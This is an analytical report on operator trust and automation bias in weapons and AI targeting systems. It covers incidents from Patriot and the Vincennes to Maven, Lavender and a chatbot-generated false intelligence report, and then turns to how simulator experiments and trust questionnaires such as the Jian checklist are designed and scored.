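# Measuring Operator Trust, Workload and Automation Bias in Simulated Weapons Control

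## What the operator of an automated weapon does, and how trust goes wrong

Some weapons can find, identify and fire on a target automatically while a person watches the display, ready to step in. Air-defence missiles have worked this way since at least the 1980s, and intelligence and targeting staff now have a similar role with software that recommends targets for air strikes. Armed forces keep a person in this role partly to catch the machine's mistakes. To test whether people do catch them, researchers mostly use simulators, where they can plant a mistake, watch how the operator responds, and ask how far the operator trusted the machine and how hard the work felt.

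### Patriot, 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and guides its own missiles to intercept them. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Each time, the computer had misidentified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

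Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, writes that the Patriot missile system fired unless the operator vetoed the shot within about ten seconds. (Cummings misdates the shootdowns to 2004.) *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track (the radar's running record of one object). Both accounts may be true, since Patriot has both modes and there was more than one shootdown, but failing to veto a shot is a different human failure from confirming one.

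On either version the crew were doing *supervisory control*: work in which a person directs and monitors a machine that carries out the task, and steps in when needed. If the missile left because nobody vetoed it, the crew showed *reliance*, which means leaving a task to the aid, or doing nothing because the aid is silent. If somebody confirmed the shot, that was *alert compliance*, acting when the aid prompts or recommends. (The phrase has nothing to do with obeying orders.)

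The mistakes divide along the same line. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation although contrary evidence was available. Cummings's version looks like an omission error, because nobody stopped the launch when the display gave no sign of a friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues classify Patriot as a commission error, but that label depends heavily on whether contrary evidence was available. It does not apply to an operator who had nothing to consult except a wrong display, because that operator had no way to know the display was wrong.

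*Automation bias*, which covers both errors, means letting an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Kahn and colleagues trace the Patriot crews' automation bias mostly to the Army. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said that it drilled routines and neglected judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. The crews became inclined towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". But the operators' excessive trust is at best part of the explanation for the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a chain of human and mechanical failures had led to them, and it faulted the displays, the software and the operating philosophy.

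*Trust* is the operator's attitude that the aid will help reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and it is distinct from using the aid. An operator with ten seconds and no second source of information might let the missile launch while doubting the display, and another might trust the display completely and still veto the launch out of caution. An experiment that records only trust or only use will miss this difference.

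An aid's *reliability* is the share of cases in which it is right. *Calibrated trust* matches the aid's reliability in the situation at hand, and *over-trust* exceeds it. That reliability is hard to judge from past performance in different conditions. A record against ballistic missiles in 1991, for example, was little evidence of how well the software would distinguish missiles from friendly jets in the crowded sky of 2003.

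Over-trust can also take the form of *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. Something close to it happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own Super Hornets during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share what they detect, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets the ship later targeted were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe identification equipment were working.

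### The Vincennes, 1988

Operators can also disregard correct information, as in the standard example of the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser, one of the first ships with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. In a common account, Aegis had correct information about the aircraft and the crew overrode it.

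According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. It is doubtful, though, that the crew overrode the system. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", and people cannot override what they have not taken in. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also found that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft. It suggested that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a large part. Neither account describes anyone who read the correct altitude and concluded that the computer was wrong.

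This affects whether the Vincennes shootdown counts as *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an aid's advice although it is as good as, or better than, the alternative. Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. They connect it with a Navy culture that prefers human decisions and has several qualified sailors help identify a track even when Aegis could do it alone. They also quote a Navy training manual which warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may be malfunctioning. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It also tells crews that if time is short and the right reply does not come, they must assume that the contact is an enemy, so a sailor could learn from it to doubt the equipment and still be quick to fire.

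The circumstances better explain the crew's decision. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew expected an attack and apparently thought they saw one. When an operator makes a wrong decision despite a correct display, the operator may have disbelieved the display, misread it or never looked at it, and the decision alone is not enough to tell which.

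### Ten levels of automation

An operator's opportunity to make these mistakes depends on how the designers divide the work between operator and machine. Researchers usually describe that division using a ten-step scale of *levels of automation*, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens wrote the familiar version in 2000.

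| Level | What the computer does | Where the weapons fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Targeting aid that gives a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Targeting aid that recommends one target |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Patriot, semi-automatic mode |
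| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Patriot, automatic mode |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | |

A targeting aid that only recommends belongs at level 3 or 4. It is a *decision aid*, software that sorts, identifies or recommends while a person keeps the decision, and someone still has to order the strike by other means. Patriot's two modes are at levels 5 and 6. An operator who does nothing prevents the launch at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

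Semi-automatic mode may be less of a safeguard in practice than it is on paper. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher who thought that a semi-automatic system run by badly trained staff is effectively fully automatic. The scale ranks what the machine allows people to do, and they may do much less. A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. Patriot has separate settings for identifying and engaging tracks, so a person can control firing at level 5 after the computer has done all of the identifying, the step that failed in 2003.

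*Rules of engagement* (ROE) are orders stating when and against whom a force may use its weapons. They can specify, for example, what an air-defence crew must establish about an unidentified aircraft before firing on it.

### Iran, Gaza and a Chinese ship

The best-known targeting aid in current use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the Pentagon reportedly also uses AI to evaluate whether the targeting is legal. These uses belong at level 3 or 4 as long as a person really decides, and the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

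Critics doubt that the operator's final decision means much at the present pace. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets well before the war. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding large language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review a target is "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics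 warn*, reported that witnesses before Congress warned in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. These are informed judgements, but none includes a measured review time.

On the first day, 28 February, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the strike was American. Maven's role is still disputed, and by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate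 entrance, but anyone checking the site against old data could easily have taken it for part of a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the school. It also reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Minab was a commission error if the people who approved the strike could have seen the note or the newer images at the time, because they would then have followed a wrong recommendation against available evidence. If they had no access to the system that held this evidence, the failure occurred earlier in the process. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Palantir responded by changing Maven so that the software re-reviews its underlying intelligence before recommending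 a target, which suggests that the company saw a problem in the data.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that staff had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to Keating's summary of the reporting, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military rejects this. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that the military does not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives. Neither account includes a log of approval times.

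Officers who approve every target pass on every error. If +972's version is right and the system is 90% reliable, one approved target in ten is wrong, the same share as there would be without an officer.

In September 2026, CNN reported a different kind of failure in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report had circulated that spring with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Israel National News (2026), which relays CNN's account in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence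 report. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the error when they looked more closely at the intelligence shortly before the operation.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not determine what the cargo was, and it remains unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Three Democratic senators have asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to examine both this episode and Minab, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. Keating thinks the ship looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, because the analyst apparently used the chatbot's answer in place of an assessment, although other people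 in the chain did check in time. Nobody has said what else the analyst checked or had available.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve such systems. The draft text before the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons also mentions automation bias. Checking whether training has reduced the bias requires a way to measure it, and incidents cannot provide one. Inquiries and reporters examine decisions because they went wrong, and nobody counts the recommendations that operators rejected, whether good or bad. Incidents therefore show why measurement matters, but not how often operators over-trust their machines. To estimate that, someone has to know how reliable the aid was, what the operator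 could see, and what the right answer was in every case, including the ones that went well.

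## Designing the simulated engagement

The experimenter writes the simulated engagement and so knows the right answer to every decision in advance. The drawback is that participants know nobody will die. Much of the design work is deciding how much realism to give up to get decisions that researchers can count.

### The setting

The cheapest setting is a paper prototype, a set of printed or sketched screens that a researcher shows to someone while asking what they would do next. In an afternoon, the researcher can find out that the rules are ambiguous or that nobody looks at the altitude reading, and a new version costs almost nothing. But participants face no time pressure and no second approaching aircraft, so the researcher learns only what they think they would do.

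A desktop task adds time pressure and can produce hundreds of decisions per person. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave people ten seconds to look at a map, pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose an artillery unit to engage it. Daly's (2002) Air Force master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, used a richer simulation of the work of weapons directors, who guide fighters from AWACS radar aircraft. In both tasks one person decides alone, whereas a Patriot battery or a cruiser has a crew, so neither task can show whether a colleague would have caught a mistake.

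A full simulator reproduces the operator's own console. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) used the Army's flight simulator for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones, whose controls the participants already knew. Each participant flew a single 60-minute mission. Software restrictions prevented the researchers from installing a task that earlier studies had validated, so they built a new aid from the simulator's functions and had to test whether it worked.

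Virtual reality adds physical movement but similarly reduces the number of decisions each participant makes. In *The impact of anthropomorphic cues and explanations on trust*, 54 people carried out military house searches by walking on a treadmill, but each completed only two missions. A live exercise, such as the Army's live-fire trials, has real equipment, noise and crews, but safety officers will not let a researcher introduce a failure that leads to a live shot being fired in error.

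A simpler setting may still show the correct direction of an effect. *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?* describes online and in-person versions of one driving experiment, in which people's decisions followed similar trends. This gives some support for using cheap experiments, although a wrong turn on a simulated campus is much less serious than a mistaken weapon launch.

### The participants

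Students are easy to recruit in large numbers, but they have little knowledge to check the aid's advice against. Daly's 40 participants were military graduate students and members of an officer-training corps, who came in uniform to make the session feel more military. None had experience with a weapons director's duties. Daly thought their inexperience may have raised both their trust in the aid and their use of it.

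Cadets are a common compromise. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person classified aircraft as friendly or enemy, received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets changed theirs roughly 0.6 times as often as the public did. (The paper gives 14% against 23% in one place and 6.5% against 11.6% in another, but the ratio is similar.)

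The researchers interpret the comparison as evidence that military education helps, and it offers some support for that. However, the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take anybody's advice, so the gap may come from skill at the task and have little to do with attitudes to machines. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the delay matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. This is a reasonable point about the task, but greater familiarity with AI could still have changed how people regard advice from an algorithm.

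The results are supposed to describe serving operators, who are hard to recruit. Wilson and colleagues planned to test 34 drone operators but tested 22 because the pandemic disrupted recruitment. Most arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and none would give up their one free day a week to take part.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports experiments with a larger military sample. They tested a close replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found algorithm aversion, especially where collateral damage would be high. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether these people would have behaved differently without scrutiny. That fair question applies to all of these experiments, and perhaps most to those with military staff, who know that their service expects them to check the aid's output.

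### A schedule with forty wrong recommendations

The designer must next choose how often the aid should be wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues used a schedule that shows the usual reasoning. The map included three enemy units and six friendly artillery units, and the aid recommended which artillery unit to pair with which enemy, such as "E2-A3". Participants could press a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. After at least 20 practice trials, they all completed the same blocks in the same order.

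The researchers wanted to compare two groups of 50 people with different variants of one gene, one giving low activity and the other high activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. The last two rows of the table come from the same 200 trials, split by whether the advice was right.

| Condition | Trials | Correct decisions, low-activity group | Correct decisions, high-activity group |
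|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 50 | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time: right advice | 160 | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time: wrong advice | 40 | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The manual block, in which participants had no aid, supplies a baseline. The high-activity group made errors on 17.5% of trials in that block and on about a quarter of the trials with wrong advice, so the wrong advice raised their error rate by about 7 percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader could conclude that they followed one bad recommendation in four. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with none.

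Practice may explain some of that, because the manual block always came first. Varying the order would separate the effect of practice from that of the aid. But participants would no longer all begin with the 50 perfect trials that gave them a good experience of the aid before its first mistake, much as a good service record might.

The researchers chose these 100 people from 795 because they had one of two contrasting combinations of gene variants, so their average percentages are not estimates for the general population, let alone for air-defence crews. Findings that link a single gene to behaviour in samples of this size have often failed to replicate, and Parasuraman and colleagues call for replication in larger samples.

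### The arithmetic of rare failures

Forty wrong recommendations per person are enough to give a coarse score that distinguishes people who usually follow bad advice from people who seldom do. If someone follows a share *p* of *n* wrong recommendations, the standard error of that share (roughly, how far chance would move it if the person took the test again) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A person who follows 10 of 40 scores 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 7 points, so their underlying rate probably lies between 12% and 38%.

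Now suppose that a study has one failure and 40 participants, and half of them miss it. The group's miss rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 points. This is the uncertainty about the whole group, whereas the earlier 7 points were the uncertainty about one person. Each participant has only one result, a catch or a miss, which is no use for deciding who needs more training. Comparing groups takes many participants. If half of operators miss the failure with one display and 30% miss it with another, researchers need roughly 90 people per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

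The formula somewhat overstates how informative the forty-failure design is, because it treats the trials as independent. An operator who catches the first bad recommendation will probably be more suspicious of the next, so forty failures in one session provide less information than forty separate tests would.

The larger objection to frequent simulated failures is that fielded systems should fail less often. An operator would have to make 40,000 decisions to see 40 failures from an aid that is right 99.9% of the time, which would take 111 hours at ten seconds each. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, it would take 200 decisions and about 33 minutes. But operators who have just seen several mistakes are likely to be more watchful than those who have seen none for months. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more automation-bias errors with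 constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent failures therefore probably make operators look more vigilant than they would be in service. Some monitoring experiments avoid this by planting a single failure late in the session, although this yields less data.

A schedule with forty failures can still provide some evidence of how people respond to an aid they have not yet seen fail. In the genotype study, participants received at least 50 correct recommendations before the first wrong one. Scoring that first failure alone across all 100 people would give a miss rate with a standard error of no more than 5 percentage points. Parasuraman and colleagues averaged it with the 39 later failures, by which time participants had had a chance to learn how reliable the aid was.

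The timing of errors can change the result even if their number stays the same. In the self-driving experiments, an early mistake significantly affected people's trust. In the dissertation *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield also found that trust fell after people experienced failures in training. Leaving failures out of the training session will therefore tend to make participants more trusting, which is appropriate if the real training course leaves them out too.

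### When a change in reliability does not change trust

Researchers often vary an aid's reliability to vary trust. Wilson and colleagues wanted a dependable way to do this so they could later study the effect of fatigue. Their operators searched for a high-value target in an area full of civilians and, as a secondary task, tested an aid that reported enemy armoured personnel carriers. Its alerts were right 90% of the time for 11 operators and 70% for the other 11. The operators had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared.

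The two groups gave almost the same answers on both of the trust questionnaires that followed. The researchers had expected a difference of one standard deviation and found less than 0.2. (For one questionnaire the report prints a test statistic of 3.0 beside a p-value of 0.77. The two are incompatible, and the statistic was presumably 0.30.)

One possible explanation is that the operators never noticed how reliable the aid was. Researchers test for this with a *manipulation check*, which measures whether participants noticed the difference the experimenter tried to create. If they did not, the experiment has not tested how that difference affects trust. Here the check succeeded, since operators with the 90% aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently. They also agreed more strongly that they believed the system over themselves when uncertain. But that was one question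 among many, and answers to a few questions will differ by chance even when the total scores do not.

Reliability may still affect trust. With 11 people in each group, chance alone could easily shift the measured difference by 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. The researchers had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as they expected. Unreliability may also have mattered little in this task, because a false alarm only made the operator look through the camera during a mission that was mainly about something else.

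Once Wilson and colleagues took fatigue and experience into account, the 90% group did trust the aid more, and the gap was widest among the most tired operators. This analysis spreads 22 people over six combinations of reliability and fatigue, fewer than four in each on average, so the result is better treated as a reason to run another experiment than as a finding. Their abstract still describes the manipulation as ineffective without modification.

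### What participants know about the aid

Trust can also change while the aid stays the same. Half of Daly's participants read in their briefing that an enemy information attack had temporarily disabled the system and that, although it was running again, its recommendations were in question. The other half read a similar briefing with no attack. Daly had hoped to manipulate the information during the scenario as well, but the computers were not powerful enough, so only the briefing differed.

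On a six-point scale, average trust was about 3.4 to 3.5 in the groups that read about an attack and 4.7 to 4.9 in the others. The groups that read about an attack accepted between 42% and 62% of the recommendations, depending on how busy they were, while the others accepted 82% to 84%. In the manipulation check, everyone who had read about the attack reported signs of one, and nobody else did. Reading a paragraph of text therefore had an effect that a 20-point difference in actual reliability did not have in the drone simulator. An experimenter who both changes the reliability and announces the change will not know which of the two affected the operators.

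The wording also matters in the West Point study. The researchers described some sources of advice as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the first kind and 4.6% from the second, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "extensively tested" sources were no more likely to be right. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but this design cannot show whether they could match their trust to an aid's actual reliability.

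They also had little chance to discover the mismatch, because only the practice rounds showed them whether they were right. Telling participants the outcome of each decision helps them calibrate their trust. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified targets. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Those who were given the accuracy figures and feedback after every response trusted the bad drone less than the rest, while those given neither trusted all four about equally. The informed students did not perform much better, though, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the figures and the feedback because the same group received both.

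In service, feedback is often slow or absent. An officer who approves a strike may not learn for months whether the software identified the target correctly. An experiment that gives feedback after every trial therefore tests how well people can calibrate their trust under favourable conditions, while omitting feedback makes the experiment closer to the job but harder to interpret.

In the genotype study, each trial ended with a new map, apparently without feedback on whether the decision had been right, so participants learned of the aid's errors only by spotting them. Participants who checked more also trusted less, with a correlation of −0.64. Distrust may have made them check, or checking may have shown them the errors that made them distrustful.

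### What participants stand to lose

Researchers cannot ethically reproduce the stakes of a real engagement, but they can give participants something to lose. Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and put them in a seven-minute air-defence simulation. Participants who scored below a set standard would lose $10 in the low-stakes group and $40 in the high-stakes group. Each participant defended one zone with four drones while an automated partner defended the neighbouring zone with another four. Participants could intervene in the partner's zone, and Shaw treated frequent intervention as a sign of low trust.

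The high-stakes group intervened more. Shaw concludes that people with more at risk may rely too little on automation and add unnecessarily to their own workload. The report describes this group as letting fewer enemies through but scoring no better, which is confusing but possible under the scoring rules. A participant earned 50 points when the partner destroyed a major threat in its own zone, but only 30 for stepping in and destroying it personally, so intervening could stop more enemies without raising the score.

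The same rules determine when intervening was worthwhile. The penalty for letting a major threat through was 30 points. If the partner had a probability *p* of stopping it, leaving it to the partner was worth 50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) points on average, which is less than the 30 points for a successful intervention whenever *p* is below 0.75. The corresponding values for lesser threats, 25, 15 and 15 points, give the same threshold. So a participant with a drone to spare was wrong to intervene only if the partner would have stopped more than three-quarters of the intruders.

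More intervention doesn't necessarily mean less trust. Two people may be equally confident in the partner, but the one with $40 at risk may still want to make sure. Satterfield describes the findings on whether trust falls as risk rises as "mixed" in a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment.

The scoring also gave worried participants a reason to shoot more, because every target was an enemy and they lost points only when one got through. By contrast, a Patriot operator who worries about hitting a friendly aircraft has reason to stop a shot. An experiment on how stakes affect that decision would need friendly aircraft in the scenario and a penalty for destroying them.

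## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Participants who keep intervening may distrust the aid, or they may have a lot to lose. A questionnaire can help show which, and it is the most direct way to measure trust because trust is an attitude. Researchers also need a record of people's actions to see whether those who report more trust rely on the aid more.

### Before, during and after

Some people are more inclined than others to trust machines in general. Researchers need to ask about this lasting tendency before a briefing or a first failure can affect the answers. They ask about trust in the particular aid during the task or just after it, when the operator has some experience with the aid.

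Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, cite a 1993 scale of attitudes to everyday devices, such as cash machines, as an example of measuring the general tendency to trust automation. A scale of trust in people is a poor substitute, because someone who trusts people may still distrust software. Pearson (2016) used a scale of this kind, giving 126 undergraduates ten items on general trust, such as "I believe in human goodness".

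A rating before the task is also useful because randomly assigned groups can differ from the start. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that was travelling with soldiers. Three groups of 15 saw displays with different amounts of information. Before the task, when they had seen only a picture of the robot, the students estimated what percentage of the time it would behave as it should. The group with the plainest display averaged 66%, and the group whose display added hazards and safe areas averaged 75%. After the task, the averages were 65% and 79%. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they might have attributed the whole 14-point gap to the display, although about 10 points of it were there before the students had used it.

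Boyce and colleagues meant the early rating to measure each student's general tendency to trust, but it probably also reflects the student's first impression of that particular robot.

### The Jian checklist

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. They developed it with James Llinas for the US Air Force, and their 1998 report describes the work in detail. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from how people use words related to trust, whereas earlier questionnaires started from a researcher's theory of what trust consists of.

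Jian and colleagues collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which of these related to trust and added others. The researchers then dropped the irrelevant and ambiguous words, leaving 96. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems and some trust in general. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of 30 of the words in 435 pairs, including "love" and "sneaky". Only ten of them did this with machines in mind. The researchers used a cluster analysis to group the words rated as similar, and wrote the questionnaire's 12 items from these groups.

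Operators rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In shortened form, the statements are:

| Distrust items | Trust items |
|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 6. I am confident in it |
| 2. It behaves in an underhanded way | 7. It provides security |
| 3. I am suspicious of its intent, action or output | 8. It has integrity |
| 4. I am wary of it | 9. It is dependable |
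| 5. It will have harmful effects | 10. It is reliable |
| | 11. I can trust it |
| | 12. I am familiar with it |

Some of these items are poorly suited to a radar. An operator who thinks that a missile system often mistakes friendly jets for missiles may still see nothing "underhanded" about it. The operator's answer to that item will then show little distrust, for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

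Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction research, raise other doubts in *Trust in Automation* (2025). Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the finished items are sentences, and they did not report how they turned the words into sentences or whether they tested the sentences. They also did not report testing whether the scale measures what it is meant to (its validity). The reviewers also noticed that the published word groups seem to match the results for trust between people instead of trust in machines. This may be only a labelling mistake, because the written description in the 1998 report fits the published groups and two of the report's diagrams appear to have swapped captions.

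To score the checklist in the original way, the researcher reverses each distrust answer by subtracting it from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and adds up all 12 numbers. The total runs from 12 to 84. Many researchers divide it by 12 to get back to a scale of 1 to 7.

This scoring treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Jian and colleagues had evidence for this, because words that people rated as close to trust were almost always rated as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But that correlation is across words, so it shows that the two ideas are opposite in meaning without ruling out that an operator could both strongly trust and strongly distrust the same aid.

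Suppose that two operators fill in the checklist after each of two sessions, with these averages:

| | Seven trust items | Five distrust items | Distrust reversed | All 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.29 |
| Operator B | 6.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.29 |

The overall average is (7 × 5.5 + 5 × 5.0)/12 for A and (7 × 6.5 + 5 × 3.6)/12 for B. Both equal 63.5/12, or 5.29, even though A is fairly confident with mild doubts and B is very confident but also quite suspicious. Someone who sees only the overall averages would miss this difference. B might have learned that the aid is excellent at tracking missiles and poor at recognising friendly aircraft, which would have been valuable to know about Patriot in 2003.

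### One attitude or two

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the single total on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot gave the colour of the sky as brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. People completed the checklist after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

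If a single attitude lay behind all 12 answers, the distrust answers should have had little in common beyond what they shared with the trust answers. They had a good deal more in common than that. On a standard measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, a model with one underlying factor scored 0.157 and a model with separate trust and distrust factors scored 0.103. Two factors therefore fitted better, though by this measure still not well. (The two-factor model did pass two other tests that the single-factor model failed.)

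Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, but much of that came from the difference between good and bad machines. Among people who had watched the same video, the correlation was weaker, at about −0.46, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. So two people who had watched the same video could easily report similar trust but quite different distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average items 1 to 5, without reversing them, into a distrust score and items 6 to 12 into a trust score. Researchers should report the two scores separately, not as a combined total. If the sample is large enough, they should also check that the scale performs as expected in their own study.

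The Army study *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) pooled 503 completed checklists from 91 people in six experiments, in which participants identified targets with an autonomous agent. It also found two factors, even though the researchers had discarded forms as contradictory if at least three distrust answers and four trust answers were the same number. That rule removes careless answers, but it can also remove those of someone who feels both trust and distrust. Item 12, on familiarity, fitted poorly with the rest, which is unsurprising because an operator can be familiar with a bad aid.

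The two factors may still not reflect two separate attitudes. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items positive, so people who misread negative statements, or who give high numbers to everything, could also produce the split. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think that theory and other evidence justify treating trust and distrust as separate. For example, positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17). This evidence is inconclusive because a habit of ticking high numbers on every questionnaire would push both correlations upwards and create the same imbalance.

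Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, examined whether the checklist could bias people's answers. Such a bias would matter more for separate trust and distrust scores than for a total. If an operator ticks one point too high on every item, both separate scores rise by a full point. The average of all twelve items rises by only 2/12, or 0.17, because the five reversed items cancel five of the other seven. Operator B may therefore be both more trusting and more suspicious than operator A, or may just tend to choose higher numbers. Asking both operators to rate a second, unrelated system would help to distinguish these explanations, because someone with that habit would give it high numbers on every item too.

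A total score can also reveal a change that the separate trust and distrust scores do not show. Wright and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which 20 people worked with four versions of an agent. In one version the agent used the person's input to fill gaps in its reasoning, and in another the person had to fill them. The total was clearly lower when the person had to fill the gaps, because it combined a small fall in trust with a small rise in distrust. Trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55, which was well within chance.

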